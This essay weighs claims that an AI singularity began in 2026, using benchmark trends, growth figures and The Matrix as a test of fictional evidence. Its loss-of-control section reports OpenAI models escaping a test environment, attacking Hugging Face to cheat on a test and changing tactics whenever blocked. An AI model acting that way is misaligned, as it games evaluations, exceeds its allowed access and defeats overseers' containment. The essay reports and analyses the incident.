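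METR found nothing like this at Anthropic. Staff said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to Indian Express. In the statement ETV Bharat quotes, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

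One of Anthropic's experiments came closer. The company gave Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research, and they achieved 97% of the available improvement, compared with the 23% two human researchers had achieved in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a large part of research. Shivam notes that Anthropic saw large gaps in its models' ability to choose goals and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

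### Loss of human control

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately weakened their safeguards. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. The clearest evidence for loss of control would be an AI system that people tried to stop and couldn't, and the break-in fell slightly short of that.

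OpenAI could still shut the models down. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Fortune that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University likewise saw reward hacking, in which the models pursued their assigned score in a way nobody intended. Marcus added that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. That is less comforting than he suggests, because somebody will probably weaken safeguards again, for a test or a worse reason.

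Control can also be collective. Marcus says people can still turn AI off if they want to, and that they don't mainly because of greed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called this a coordination failure in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Gao is right, people could control every individual machine and still be unable to control the pace of development. In July, more than 1,100 researchers signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, which suggests they thought control was in danger but not yet lost. Even Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who is more worried than most, wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months".

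### Loss of predictability

If we had reached Vinge's wall, forecasts that used to work should now be failing, even over short periods and in areas far from AI. Some forecasts about AI, including those for mathematics, have failed badly. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, whereas METR put Anthropic's total speed-up at about 1.9.

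These were mistakes about how fast AI would improve, and they don't show that people's whole understanding of the world has failed. The IMF still publishes growth forecasts, and nobody has shown that those forecasts have become useless since January. People disagree more than usual about the near future. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while Marcus thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade. But experts' dates for human-level AI were also decades apart in 2016, when hardly anyone thought a singularity had begun.

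### Intelligence beyond all humans

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, so no such machine exists if people are still better at even one important activity. Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists ten tasks that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. Marcus thinks current systems can do at most two of them.

Nick Bostrom points to a more general weakness in current models, their failure to keep learning as they work. Using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". That would be a serious handicap in research, where people often need months to learn why an approach keeps failing.

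Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think the comparison is confused, because there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and does badly at others that a child can do, which makes it hard to say when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence in general. Good's definition avoids this problem because it requires only a list of activities, not a single scale.

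Clark could accept all this. AI might greatly speed up science while remaining worse than people at many things, if the tasks it does well are the ones that were holding researchers back. In July, for example, mathematicians used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. That result didn't depend on whether the model could also do the other things on Marcus's list.

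### Explosive economic growth

The definition based on economic growth is the easiest to check, and the world economy is far from meeting it. Nordhaus set the threshold at 20% a year. The IMF puts world growth in 2026 at 3.1%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said AI could add up to half a percentage point a year if countries handle it well.

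Clark's lecture included an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Over four years, that is

(44/30.77)^(1/4) − 1 = 9.4% a year

This would be astonishing for a rich country, but it is less than half of Nordhaus's threshold.

The Collisons' evidence is also economic. Stripe told Kahn that since January the number of companies formed through Atlas, its incorporation service, had more than doubled. New sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. Some of the increase may have come from Stripe winning business from competitors. The Nasdaq Economic Institute avoided that problem by using Census Bureau data, and found only 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little growth in the formation of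 larger ones. A one-person firm may also do work that its owner used to do as an employee, in which case it adds little to output.

Weak growth now counts against the claim that an economic singularity has already arrived, but it doesn't rule out a singularity in the 2030s.

### A series that diverges

Kahn writes that the "extraordinary acceleration of change" is not up for debate. But change can be very fast without accelerating, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best public data series for telling the difference.

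Epoch AI looked at the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) that set a new record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their scores all fall within about 2.2 points of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. Comparing only o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, gives a rise of almost 16 points a year.

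That is fast by earlier standards. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the leading score began rising faster around April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the oldest data are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% later that year. Both changes roughly coincide with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, as one would expect if a better method had raised the rate once.

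Whether the rate has risen again depends on where one divides the data. It was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the dividing point is GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, and Lorica reports that METR found about the same speed-up when it included models from other companies. But GPT-5 Pro is also the model furthest below Epoch's line, so dividing there makes earlier progress look unusually slow and later progress unusually fast, and the straight line summarizes the data better.

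Even so, a singularity a few years away could easily be hidden in these data. Suppose the index is a logarithm of capability, and capability follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the start of 2029. The index is then

I(t) = I₀ + c·ln((t* − t₀)/(t* − t))

where I₀ is the score at the starting date t₀ and t* is the date of the singularity. For the curve to pass through both o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, c has to be about 50. Between those two models, the curve is never more than 1.7 points from a straight line, which is less than the distance of some individual models from Epoch's line. The difference becomes obvious only later.

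| Date | Straight line | Hyperbola that ends in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 171 | 175 |
| July 2027 | 178 | 189 |
| January 2028 | 186 | 209 |
| July 2028 | 193 | 244 |

Epoch's 90% prediction interval for January 2027 runs from 166 to 176, so a score of 175 then would not be surprising on either view. By the middle of 2027, scores on the index should rule out one of these two curves. Epoch's data also cover only released models, whereas METR's higher estimate for Anthropic relies partly on three internal models that finished training between July and October.

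The combined revenue of leading AI companies looks more explosive, but its acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that this revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. When two companies grow at different constant rates, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one becomes a larger share of the total, but it can't exceed the faster company's rate. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth was 45%, according to Infobae. If that is the increase over the previous quarter, it comes to 4.4-fold a year, well below the earlier tenfold rate.

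The time between Anthropic's main model releases also seemed to be heading for zero. It fell from 444 days to 186 and then 73, according to Forbes figures that Shivam cites. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before, so the milestone formula implied infinitely many releases within about the next 50 days. Instead, the gap has averaged roughly 60 days in 2026.

### Why the start could go unnoticed

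Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, is cut off from the rest of the universe, but to them "everything still seems the same as before". If AI progress is like this, people at the start might see only another good year for AI. They would also get used to each new ability, as Altman's essay predicted, and the statistics would arrive late. Epoch AI, for example, was still publishing evidence in April 2026 that progress had sped up in 2024.

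The comparison doesn't support Altman's claim, though. If nobody inside can tell whether they have crossed the horizon, his claim that they have is no more reliable than Marcus's denial.

Bostrom's comparison also suggests why the question is so hard to settle in 2026. Whether a place is inside an event horizon depends on whether light from it will ever escape. Whether a singularity has "begun" depends on the future in much the same way, so anyone who says that it has is making a forecast. If AI keeps accelerating until 2030, historians may well choose 2026 as the start, but if progress levels off in 2028, the same benchmark scores and 722 papers will look like the steep part of a logistic curve.

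A forecast must rule out some outcomes. Suppose someone counts a dramatic change in daily life as evidence for the singularity, but also counts an ordinary year, reasoning that the singularity is gentle. They treat an AI escaping from its test environment as confirmation, but also an AI working obediently, reasoning that the singularity is going well. Their claim is compatible with any possible 2030, so it gives no information about what 2030 will be like.

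Clark could fairly easily make his claim testable. His argument starts from the falling productivity of research, so he could say how much it should recover, in which fields and by what year. His date of 2028 for AI that designs its own successors is already testable, as is Marcus's view that there will be no singularity this decade.

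## What The Matrix says, and why fictional timelines are weak evidence

Clark and Marcus were making forecasts, so later events can show which of them was right. *The Matrix*, which Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed, is a story. Nobody in the film mentions the 2020s, though some people read it as a prediction that the singularity would come in that decade. The date in the film is also for the birth of AI, which need not be a singularity.

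### The date in the film

The hero, a programmer called Neo, believes that he lives in 1999. Morpheus, a rebel leader, frees him from a computer simulation and tells him that the year is "closer to 2199". Machines have won a war against humanity. They keep people unconscious in pods, use their bodies as a power source, and run the simulation to keep them docile.

In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript of the film, Morpheus dates the birth of AI to "some point in the early twenty-first century". He says the rebels "know for certain" that it happened then, but admits that they have "only bits and pieces of information". They don't know what year it is or which side started the war.

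Suppose "early" means the first third of the century, from 2001 to 2033, and every year in that range is equally likely. Then the chance that AI was created in the 2020s is about 30% (10/33). So even someone who believed everything Morpheus says would think AI was more likely to have been created outside the 2020s.

It is unclear who first read the line as referring to the 2020s, but an answer on Moviemistakes, a website about errors in films, shows how such a reading can arise. In it, Johnson (2004) wrote that the war began "early in the 21st century", which he took to mean "anywhere between 2000-2025". However, Morpheus uses the phrase for the birth of AI and gives no date for the war.

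The passage of time may also have made the 2020s seem more likely, even though the film had not changed. At the start of 2020, 14 years of the 2001 to 2033 range remained, ten of them in the 2020s. For a viewer who thought that AI had not yet been born, the chance that it would be born in the 2020s had risen from 30% to 71%.

The wider fiction around the films contains one date from the 2020s. According to Matrix Wiki, a fan encyclopaedia, the nameplate of a hovercraft called the *Pequod* gives the year 2026. This is a date for the ship, not for AI, and if it counts as a prediction, it has failed, since nobody has built a flying ship of that kind.

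### Why the retellings disagree

The sequels cast doubt on Morpheus as a historian. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the program that designed the simulation tells Neo that it is older than he knows and that this is its sixth version. The blog post *When Does "The Matrix" (1999) Take Place?* assumes that each version lasted about a century and adds five of them to Morpheus's estimate:

2199 + 5 × 100 = 2699

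On that reading, Morpheus misdates the present by about 500 years, and the present is presumably easier to date than an event before the war. Some of the rebels' beliefs also come from the machines. SlashFilm's *The Entire Matrix Timeline Finally Explained* describes how two programs invented the prophecy that Morpheus has spent his life trying to fulfil. His date for AI could still be right, but a viewer can't simply rely on it.

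People who have tried to write a full chronology give different dates, partly because they also use *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of animated films that tells the history of the war. The Associated Press compiled a timeline that year, and The Kurzweil Library's *A surreal timeline* (2003) reproduces part of it. TV Tropes, a website on storytelling conventions, has a later one.

| Account | Birth of AI | Year when Neo is freed |
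|---|---|---|
| Morpheus | Early twenty-first century | About 2199 |
| Associated Press | 2010 to 2060 | Not in the published extract |
| Matrix Wiki | Early twenty-first century, as the rebels' belief | Not stated |
| SlashFilm | Late twenty-first century | Hundreds of years after the war |
| TV Tropes | Late twenty-first century | 2799 |

In the Associated Press timeline, people build intelligent robots for construction and domestic work over fifty years, and the robots start to resent humans in 2075. David Moton, an English professor, complained to the Kurzweil Library that the journalist "didn't do his homework", because the timeline ignored the repeated destruction of the human city.

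Even Matrix Wiki is inconsistent about dates. Agent Smith, a program that hunts the rebels, says the machines modelled their simulation on "the peak of your civilization". One page of the wiki places this peak in the early twenty-first century and another at the end of the twentieth. The second date is clearly right, since Smith is looking out over a simulated 1999.

These disagreements are normal for a story that several people extended over more than twenty years. When two accounts of a real event contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a historian can look for a document that settles the matter. No such document exists for the birth of AI in *The Matrix*, because the event never happened. The Wachowskis could have changed the date in a fifth film, and the new date would have been just as correct.

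### Whether the film describes a singularity

People have linked the film to the singularity since at least 2003, when MIT Technology Review's *Why Matrix3 Doesn't Matter* argued that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* tell the same story, in which machines become smarter than people and improve much faster. It noted that Vinge called the rise of such machines the singularity.

In Morpheus's account, as in Good's intelligence explosion, machines make more machines. He says that the first AI was "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines". But he does not say that each generation was more intelligent than the last, which is the central claim in Good's argument. His description would also fit an AI that made identical copies of itself.

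The machines in the film are also far from ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Smith has to interrogate Morpheus for the access codes to the human city, fails to get them, and then loses a fight to Neo. By then the machines have had at least a century to improve themselves, or about six centuries if the sequels are right.

The story fits definitions based on loss of control better. Smith says that human civilization became the machines' civilization "as soon as we started thinking for you", but in *The Animatrix* the loss of control takes a long time. The machines begin as servants and builders. After one of them kills its owners and a court sentences it to death, people start destroying the others. The survivors establish their own city, which becomes an economic power. The United Nations refuses to recognise it, human armies attack it with nuclear weapons, and the machines eventually win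 the war.

The nameplate on Morpheus's ship reads "MADE IN THE USA YEAR 2069 A.D." If that is accurate, the United States still had working factories in 2069, decades after the birth of AI. A viewer who took the chronology seriously and defined the singularity as loss of human control would date it to the last third of this century. To get a singularity in the 2020s from the film, a viewer would have to read "early" narrowly and assume that a singularity begins as soon as AI exists.

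### Forecasts that the film may echo

By the time the Wachowskis made the film, the early twenty-first century was a common choice of date. In 1993 Vinge had named 2005 to 2030, and Moravec had expected suitable computers in the 2020s. The directors were interested in this kind of writing, and had Keanu Reeves read *Out of Control* before he read the script. It is a 1994 book on machines and living systems by Kevin Kelly, who later criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart.

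This does not show that the filmmakers copied the date from anyone. They may have needed no source, because the plot already limited the choice. The simulation reproduces the audience's world just before AI, so the birth of AI has to come after 1999, but soon enough for the audience to feel threatened. The early twenty-first century meets both conditions, whatever the state of AI research.

If the filmmakers took the date from Vinge or Moravec, the film adds nothing to a forecast that already takes account of those two. Including it would count the same evidence twice.

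### How far the film should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a singularity in the 2020s, then learns that The Matrix (1999) put the birth of AI in the early twenty-first century. If the Wachowskis were equally likely to choose that date whether or not a singularity was coming in the 2020s, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her forecast stays at 5%.

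Could the ratio be above 1? The future cannot have affected the script, so any connection must run through something in the 1990s that influenced both the writers and the later course of AI. For example, if AI was going to advance quickly, research in the 1990s may have looked slightly more promising, and screenwriters may have noticed. Suppose that 22 of every 100 films about AI would choose the early twenty-first century in that case, compared with 20 otherwise. The ratio is 22/20, or 1.1. Her new odds are 1.1 to 19, and the probability is

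1.1/(1.1 + 19) = 5.5%

The table shows what other ratios would do to the same forecast.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of a singularity in the 2020s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 20.8% |
| 19 | 50.0% |

For the film to raise the probability of a singularity in the 2020s from 5% to 50%, the Wachowskis would have to have been 19 times as likely to write the line if one was coming as if one was not. It is hard to think of anything two film directors could have known in the late 1990s that would justify such a ratio. Even a ratio of 1.1 may be too high for a forecaster who has studied computing trends, because she already knows most of what could have influenced the directors.

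The film is much better evidence about 1999 than about the date of a singularity. The line shows that a large audience could accept, as the background to a thriller, that AI would arrive within a few decades.

### How often stories hit by chance

Many stories about AI include a date, so a few will be right by luck. Suppose 40 stories each name a year, and the years are spread evenly and independently over a century. Each story has a 10% chance of landing in a particular decade, so the chance that at least one does is

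1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%

If 40 films each set a singularity in a year picked independently at random from the same century, an average of four will name any given decade. So if a singularity does happen in the 2020s, journalists will probably find several films that appear to have predicted it. The chance that at least one film names the exact year is about 33%.

Real stories are not evenly spread. Writers often prefer the near future, so some decades get more than their share. They also borrow from one another, which reduces the number of independent guesses. These four well-known works all give dates that have passed:

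| Work | Event | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, a play by Karel Čapek (1920) | Artificial workers kill almost all of humanity | Usually given as about 2000 |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | An intelligent computer kills most of a spaceship's crew | 2001 |
| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Artificial people are almost impossible to tell from real ones | November 2019 |
| The *Terminator* films (from 1984) | A military computer starts a nuclear war | 29 August 1997 |

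None of these events happened on time, so anyone who relied on the dates in these famous stories would have been wrong. That isn't evidence that the events will never happen.

Writers and publishers also move the dates. *Terminator 3*, released in 2003, postponed the nuclear war to 2004. Philip K. Dick set *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the novel behind *Blade Runner*, in 1992, and later editions changed the year to 2021. These dates were changed because the old ones had passed or were about to and the stories needed to take place in the future, not because of new evidence, as a forecaster's might be.

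Loose scoring would produce more hits, because someone who chooses the event after seeing what happened can find a match for almost any year. HAL, the computer in *2001*, becomes operational in January 1992 in the film and in 1997 in the novel. HAL wins at chess in the film, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so a fan could count that year as a success for the novel, and for *The Terminator* too.

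### Why a story can seem like evidence

Few people would say that a film is evidence about the future, but experiments suggest that stories can influence beliefs anyway.

Fictional timelines are weak evidence partly because detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the first to happen too. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the detailed version and 0.14% for the simple one.

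The invasion made the break in relations seem more likely because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect with natural disasters. People rated a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people as more likely than a flood anywhere in North America that drowned as many.

In *The Matrix*, each event leads to the next. People celebrate the creation of AI, then fight it and block out the sun to cut off its power, and the machines use human bodies for power instead. Each step makes the next seem natural, but it also makes the whole story less probable. If there are six such steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 1.6%.

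Imagining an event can also make people expect it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. Carroll got a similar result when he asked students to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team. Nobody had learned anything new about the candidates or the team. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. A two-hour film makes its events easy to bring to mind.

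People also pick up false facts from fiction. For *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) wrote short stories in which characters made claims about the real world, some of them false. Participants read the stories and then took a general-knowledge test. They did better on questions when a story had given the right answer, and gave more wrong answers when it had given a false one. Many also believed they had known the false answers before the experiment.

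That last result matters most for dates, because someone who remembers hearing that AI would arrive in the early twenty-first century, but not where they heard it, may treat it as general knowledge. A warning may not prevent this. In a follow-up study, Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) found that telling people in advance that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less.

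None of these experiments used a film about AI or involved forecasting the date of a singularity, and the effects may be weaker for something people have thought about for years. The experiments show that a story can change a forecast without providing any evidence, but they don't measure how much *The Matrix* has changed forecasts.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument against using stories in this way in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he had used the term since a talk in 2003. Fictional evidence means a story's events treated as if someone had observed them. Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac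 Asimov's robots.

He argues in part that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, even though its scenario may be much more likely than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots.

The plot of *The Matrix* needs billions of sleeping humans, so the machines use them as power plants, even though the physics doesn't work. Morpheus says that a body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat, though he doesn't say over what period. That is about 26 megajoules, or 6,300 kilocalories, which is more than twice what a typical adult gives off in a day. A more serious problem is that the heat comes from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food directly. They also have "a form of fusion",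 which should make the people unnecessary. Given how loosely the film treats energy, it would be odd to assume that its date is a careful estimate.

Stories also leave out uncertainty, so correcting for a writer's love of drama would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A writer who mentions a weapon or a date has to choose one. The Wachowskis could have written the same line even if they thought that AI was equally likely to arrive in any decade of the twenty-first century, or that it would never arrive.

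He also calls the scenario in which machines put people in capsules "a 100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. A claim that needs 100 bits to reach even odds starts at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. After 98 bits, the odds are 1 to 4, and another eight bits bring them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this possibility rather than countless others. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true skips that step. A likelihood ratio of 1.1, by comparison, provides about 0.14 bits.

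The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and the date is a much simpler claim than the capsules. Picking one decade out of a century takes just over three bits. But asking "Will it happen in the 2020s, as in *The Matrix*?" still singles out one decade for no good reason. It also directs attention to a war between humans and robots, when the important question may be how quickly AI research speeds up.

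Yudkowsky doubts that viewers believe films are real, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*. He thinks they treat the story as a precedent, as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth. When people object that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, they sound as if they were describing a real war on Alpha Centauri.

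Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether brain-computer links would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of someone who did not exist. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect what Vinge really expected.

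A fictional timeline can still be very weak evidence. A writer's choices can depend on what the writer knows, so the likelihood ratio need not be exactly 1. The fallacy is treating the story's events as the evidence, rather than the writer's decision to write them.

### The record of science-fiction writers

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that some science-fiction writers know a lot about technology. If their forecasts are good, their stories may deserve some weight.

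Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he describes the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were famous for being entertaining rather than for being right. Choosing them this way avoids the common mistake of looking only at people whose guesses came true.

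Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. It scored hundreds of these predictions for accuracy and difficulty. The difficulty scale ran from things people already generally knew to predictions with no trend to extrapolate from. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Share correct | Karnofsky's view |
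|---|---|---|
| Asimov | About half | Very impressive, because the predictions were detailed and not obvious |
| Clarke | About half | Less impressive, because the correct ones were easier |
| Heinlein | About 35% | Bad |

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) called the writers' record not great but not terrible. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions showed little foresight, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have found one, so one of the two had to be correct.

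Other graders have been harsher on professional futurists. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and finds the trend-watcher John Naisbitt too vague to score. As with Kurzweil's predictions, the percentages depend heavily on which statements the grader counts and how strictly the grader judges them. Karnofsky accepts that there is no benchmark for a good score, so readers have to judge how hard the predictions were.

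Arb's study is moderately good evidence that thoughtful people can say something useful about technology decades ahead. But Arb took no predictions from the writers' stories, so the study isn't evidence about fiction. Predictions taken from stories might be much less accurate. Asimov wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Mount Everest, and according to the British magazine Big Issue, it came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the summit. He told this anecdote to show that he was no prophet. Clarke, by contrast, suggested in a 1964 television interview that surgeons might one day operate on patients in distant countries. He said that he was serious, which readers could not have known if he had put the idea in a novel.

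Vinge is the clearest case, because he dated the same kind of event in a novel and in an essay. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), nearly all of humanity disappears in the twenty-third century, possibly because of a singularity. In his essay seven years later, he expected superhuman intelligence by 2030. He might have changed his mind in between, but more likely, the novel needed the extra time for its plot. Although Vinge had thought about the singularity more carefully than almost any other novelist, a reader who took his forecast from his fiction would have been about two centuries away from the date he argued for.

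### Stories as hypotheses and as causes

Fiction can still help people notice possibilities. In *The Animatrix*, people lose control partly because they depend on machine labour and the machines' own economy then outgrows theirs. This suggests the hypothesis that people could lose control without any sudden attack. An economist could look for signs of this, such as a falling share of income going to workers. Those signs would be the evidence, and their strength would not depend on where the hypothesis came from.

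Yudkowsky worries that remembered stories, used this way, "substitute for seeing" and stop people from thinking of other possibilities. That seems right for someone who knows only one film about AI. The objection is weaker against someone who uses stories to add to a long list of possibilities and then looks for evidence about each one.

A story can also affect what people build. Wolfram (2018), in *Learning about the Future from 2001*, writes that *2001* influenced people who built later technology, including himself. When his company launched Wolfram|Alpha, a system that answers factual questions, in 2009, one of its error messages was HAL's apology to the astronaut Dave for refusing an order. (One user asked how the system knew that his name was Dave.)

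If enough engineers copy a story, its content becomes evidence about the future, because it helps to cause that future. Such stories are better evidence of how a technology will be designed than of when it will arrive. A film can give engineers the idea of a computer that talks, but to bring about a singularity in a particular decade, it would have to change the pace of research. *The Matrix* could have sped research up by attracting people to AI, or slowed it down by making them more worried about it. Nobody has shown that it had either effect.

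### When a fictional date would be informative

A date from a story deserves more weight if the writer says outside the story that it is a real forecast and explains how they arrived at it. Readers can then check the reasoning separately from the plot. The date should also be precise enough to be proved wrong, and it should rest on information that other forecasts have not used.

*AI 2027* is much closer to a forecast than *The Matrix* is. It is also a story, with characters and a plot, but forecasters wrote it and published their models, so readers could work out a new date when real progress fell behind the scenario's numbers. Readers can't do the same for *The Matrix*, because the film gives no figures for anything between 1999 and the war.

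The forecast's weight as evidence then comes from the models and the record, and would be almost the same if the forecasters had published a table instead of a story. The story makes the forecast easier to understand, but probably also more persuasive than it should be, for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman found.

### If the singularity comes in the 2020s

If the executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun turn out to be right, *The Matrix* will deserve very little credit, though people will probably say the film predicted the singularity.

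One reason is that a hit is weak evidence of foresight when hits are common. Suppose that one in 100 writers of dated AI stories has real insight and names the right decade half the time, while the rest name it 10% of the time by luck. If a story turns out to be right, the chance that its writer had real insight is

(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 4.8%

The chance that the writer wasn't just lucky rises from 1% to almost 5%, which still leaves a 95% chance of luck. For *The Matrix*, the chance that it wasn't luck should be lower, because "early twenty-first century" covers about three decades and is easier to get right by luck.

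A fair grader would also have to score everything else Morpheus says. He describes a single machine consciousness, whereas several companies now have competing models. He says all of humanity celebrated together, but many Americans in YouGov's poll thought AI could destroy humanity. The war, the darkened sky and the power plants would count too. Anyone who counts the date but dismisses the rest as fiction is picking the successes after seeing the results.

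Vinge would have a much better claim than *The Matrix*, because he gave his reasons and said in advance what people should see if he was wrong. If superhuman intelligence appears in 2029, that will support his method, and other forecasters could use it again. They couldn't do the same with *The Matrix*, because the Wachowskis gave no method for arriving at its date.
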